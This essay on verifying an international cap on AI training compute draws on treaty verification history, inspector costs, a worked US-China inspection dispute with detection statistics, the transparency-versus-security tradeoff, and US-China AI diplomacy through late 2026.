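Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their case for an international inspectorate on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Institutions supplied the inspectors in 47.4% of multilateral cases but only 4.9% of bilateral ones. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database and gives enough figures to work out the counts. The parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms and 20 of the 38 multilateral ones. Of the other multilateral mechanisms, ten used a body created by the treaty and eight used an outside body. The percentages are shares of mechanisms rather than treaties, and a single detailed treaty can contribute many mechanisms.

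The number of inspection pairs explains the pattern. Two states that inspect each other form one pair, but the OPCW's 193 members would form 18,528. If a cap covered only the United States and China, they would probably start by inspecting each other, since they would have little practical need for a commission. That need would arise once the cap covered chips in other countries.

The database records what negotiators wrote down, so it can't show whether the mechanisms worked. It starts too late to include the Allied inspectors in Germany or the neutral ones in Korea. Chennery and colleagues find that institutions are responsible for nine of 13 challenge mechanisms, and conclude that the institutions' credibility matters when states are adversaries. They may be right, but no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection.

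Clauses that protect national technical means and ban concealment would be useful for a compute cap, since they would forbid a state to cover a data centre's cooling equipment to hide it from satellites. Negotiators would have a precedent in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original signatories and contains both kinds of clause. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless think it would be novel for a multilateral treaty to protect national technical means. All ten clauses in the database that do so are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment, so the database must omit the 1990 treaty or classify it differently.

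In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from the database on how intensive their verification provisions are. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines six features, including the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. The strategic arms treaties START I (58.7) and New START (56.8) scored highest, followed by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.7) and the Iran nuclear deal (48.8). The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. The exact numbers depend on weights the team chose, but the ranking fits their conclusion that verification depends more on politics than on how dangerous the weapon is.

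None of the four agreements at the top of the ranking still operates, but the Biological Weapons Convention does. Deep inspection may give governments more information without keeping them in the agreement. Wan and colleagues expect oversight of advanced AI to remain selective and relatively unintrusive. Chennery and colleagues recommend starting with each government's oversight of its own AI companies and building an international inspectorate for the longer term.

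### Paying the inspectors

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. An AI inspector could probably find a better-paid job within weeks, whereas nuclear inspectors have few such options. The OPCW already loses experienced staff because it limits their employment to seven years.

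Shavit's scheme needed 232 inspectors for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 2,300 for a limit of 10²⁴. At $500,000 per inspector, that would cost $116 million a year for the first limit and $1.15 billion for the second. $116 million is already more than the OPCW's annual budget. A commission could save money by paying industry salaries only to the people who judge whether a training record is genuine, since counting chips and checking seals requires more common skills. It could also borrow engineers from AI companies, but they would later return to firms that compete with the ones they had inspected. UNSCOM had the same problem with staff on loan from governments.

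The source of the money matters as much as the amount. Under the OPCW's scale, the United States and China would together owe about 42% of the budget, and both have been paying the IAEA late. UNMOVIC avoided relying on such contributions by taking 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue. The same levy on a million new H100s a year, at 2025 prices of about $31,000 each, would raise roughly $250 million annually. This would pay industry salaries to the inspectors needed for the looser limit, but not to all those needed for the stricter one.

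### A dispute over two failed checks

Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a Chinese company rents 10,000 H100s in a Southeast Asian country. The company declares that it uses them to answer customers' questions.

The data centre is in neither of the two countries, so inspectors need the host's consent. The Allied inspectors of the 1920s met the same obstacle when the German army moved work to the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues would offer the host security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses if it joined, and threaten sanctions if it refused. A multilateral treaty of the kind Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would place the same duties on every member, but it wouldn't bind a host that stayed out.

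If the host won't join, the supplier could make inspection of the chips a condition of sale. Inspectors could then check those 10,000 chips but no others in the country. The IAEA has similar agreements with India, Israel and Pakistan that cover particular items. Small host states might prefer to share inspectors with their neighbours. The Future Society's *Buyer Beware* (2026), which concerns AI-enabled weapons in Africa, cites the African Commission on Nuclear Energy as a precedent for pooled verification.

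The host agrees, and inspectors rerun 60 randomly chosen entries from the company's log for the past 60 days. Two fail to match. A hidden run large enough to break the cap would take up about 5% of the log, so it would cause three mismatches on average. But a faulty chip or a careless record could also make honest work fail to match. If that happens 1% of the time, a government that had put the chance of a hidden run at 20% should now put it at about 31%, which justifies more questions but not an accusation. Mismatched samples exposed a false declaration in North Korea, while most of the gaps in Iraq came from missing records.

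Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let an anomaly trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. They argue that formal challenges go unused when a violator has a powerful patron. Patronage can't be the whole explanation, because nobody has used the chemical convention's procedure against states without a patron either. An automatic trigger would help whether or not the violator has a patron, but somebody would still have to decide how many mismatches count as an anomaly. The table uses the same assumptions as before.

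| Mismatches that trigger a visit | Chance of a visit if there is a hidden run | Needless visits per 1,000 honest sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | 453 |
| 2 | 88% | 121 |
| 3 | 70% | 22 |

If one mismatch were enough to trigger a visit, a commission watching 1,000 honest sites of this size would make about 450 needless visits every two months, a faster pace than UNMOVIC managed in Iraq. If it took three, the commission would not have acted on the two mismatches in this case. Rerunning another 300 entries first would take less effort than a visit. Honest work should produce about three more mismatches and a hidden run about 18, so the result would nearly settle whether the site had hidden a run.

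The company refuses to supply the extra records, citing its customers' privacy. Inspectors ask to enter the building, and the host makes them wait five days while it consults lawyers. The commission in Vietnam once waited 97 days for consent before recalling its team. Five days would be roughly normal for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it's too long for a strict compute cap. In that time, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to break the cap again, and the company can copy a finished model to another country.

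Scher and colleagues address the problem of delay by giving inspectors continuous access to monitored sites. The 1987 missile treaty is a good precedent. Under it, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Daley would have the chips report on their work during training, so that a warning came before the model was finished. If neither method was available, a treaty could require the operator to switch off disputed chips until inspectors arrived, so that delaying them would cost the operator money and bring it no benefit.

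When the inspectors get in, they find that somebody has deleted part of the log. The American member of the council calls this a breach, and the Chinese member calls it a technical fault. With two equal members, a majority requires both votes, so the council cannot decide unless the treaty sets a rule for ties. The neutral commission in Korea split in the same way over the aircraft at Uiju. Scher and colleagues support independent verification by both governments, so the United States could still act on its own evidence. It did so in Korea in 1957, and the limit on weapons collapsed for both sides.

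A third member could break the tie, as India did in Vietnam in 1962, but Britain and the Soviet Union then accepted only the parts of the finding that suited them. The World Trade Organization's rule might work better, because the technical body's finding would stand unless both members rejected it. The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would not help, because it determines whether inspectors go in but not what their report means. Even a finding that nobody can veto may have little effect. Russia and China could not stop UN sanctions on Iran from returning in 2025, but they refused to recognise them.

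If a breach is found, Scher and colleagues would allow coalition members to escalate from sanctions to disrupting a project. Against a nuclear power this threat is hard to believe, and military strikes ended inspections in both Iraq and Iran. Daley suggests consequences that increase in steps, starting with enhanced inspection or the suspension of market access. Such penalties are smaller but more likely to follow a breach, so they can meet the deterrence condition with a lower chance of detection. If a penalty of three times the gain has a 30% chance of following an agreed finding, inspectors need an 83% chance of detecting a breach. If a penalty of half the gain has a 90% chance, they need 74%.

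### When better monitoring reveals more

Daley's central argument is that verification problems make each other harder to solve. To judge whether a training run stayed below a threshold, a monitor might ask which chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers would also show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security, but Daley thinks AI makes it worse because better analytical tools can find more in the same data. Even a series of summary reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with more powerful tools.

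An inspected state that fears spying will hand over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it complies. Politicians who dislike the agreement can then cite this doubt to demand stricter checks. Those checks require more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

Negotiations on a nuclear test ban in early 1963 show how political the required standard of verification can be. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides bargained over inspections. The Soviet leader Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither figure came from a scientific calculation. Opponents of a ban also emphasised that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology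 and construction. The treaty that governments signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Whether better tools help or hurt depends on what they improve most. Suppose that one unit of access adds d to the chance of detecting a breach and reveals l of the inspected state's secrets. To reach a required chance of detection p, inspectors need p/d units of access, which reveal

p × l/d.

If better analysis doubles d and triples l, the inspected state loses 50% more secrets for the same assurance. If it doubles d but raises l by only 20%, the state loses 40% fewer. Daley claims only that a stronger monitor can make agreement harder, and he gives no measurements showing which case is more likely. The political part of his argument concerns p, the required chance of detection. If legislators insist on 90% instead of 50%, the state loses 80% more secrets, even if 50% would have been enough to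 deter violations.

Managed access, as under the chemical convention, is one way to reduce l. A commission could apply it with a sealed power sensor that reported only whether a chip had deviated from its declared work. Daley calls the general requirement filterability, meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. UNSCOM would have failed this test because American technicians secretly put listening equipment into its camera system.

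Methods of limited disclosure aim to do the same with mathematics. A zero-knowledge protocol, for example, lets an operator prove a statement without revealing anything else, under stated assumptions. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced how much information leaked in six narrow verification tasks. He adds that this work doesn't show the methods would withstand a hostile state across a whole agreement, and that no protocol can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

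These methods also cannot hide a site's location from the people who visit it. An attacker could use a complete registry of data centres as a target list, just as one could use the location of Iran's uranium. Sealed sensors don't solve this problem. It would matter less for commercial sites whose locations are already public.

Daley proposes that both sides test the verification methods together before they negotiate, with agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat, so that opponents can't keep raising the standard. A group of scientists did this for the test-ban treaty, but it took two decades. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles, which companies and independent researchers could begin unofficially. Governments can also leave out of a treaty what they can't agree to inspect, as they did in 1963. For compute, the equivalent would be a looser cap that covered only training runs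 too large to hide, which would require less access than a strict cap.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Before the US and Chinese presidents met in Washington in September 2026, two members of an unofficial dialogue between the countries published proposals on military AI, which the Straits Times described in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that only humans should be able to launch AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed red lines against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents. The reported proposals are rules of conduct and include no compute cap or inspectors. Without a way to check what software the other's military uses,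 each side would have to trust the other to comply.

The governments agreed on less, setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while China calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November.

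US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the proposed talks with China would not cover export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Khaama Press's *US Proposes AI Security Hotline With China Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*. The talks would therefore leave out the supply chain that a chip registry would depend on.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a White House accord. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it. Its auditors might gain experience that a commission could later use, but the accord gives no foreign government a right to see their findings.

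US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The details of the incident channel were still undecided that day, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported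 continuing disputes over AI chips. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

None of these agreements limits training compute or gives anyone the right to inspect data centres. An incident channel can reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but it carries only what each government chooses to report.

Inspection inside AI companies would also require China to change its domestic rules. The analyst Poe Zhao says in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but an outside evaluator has no continuing role in a laboratory during development. He adds that the American proposal for such evaluators is not yet regulation either.

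Researchers have gone further than their governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper from late November, Chinese and Western researchers argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). NIPP (2026) considers the whole approach a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and arms control was built for counting weapons. This objection is fair against a treaty that claims to limit AI as such, but weaker against a cap on large training runs. NIPP itself says the two countries are competing over inputs such as compute, chip factories and energy, and inspectors can measure those.

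A historical objection is harder to answer. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. It suggests reconsidering an idea from the early nuclear era, an international monopoly. Monitoring would be less invasive, presumably because inspectors would only have to check that nobody else was training a large model, not measure each permitted run. But the United States and China would have to hand their most advanced AI work to a shared body, which seems an even larger concession than admitting inspectors.
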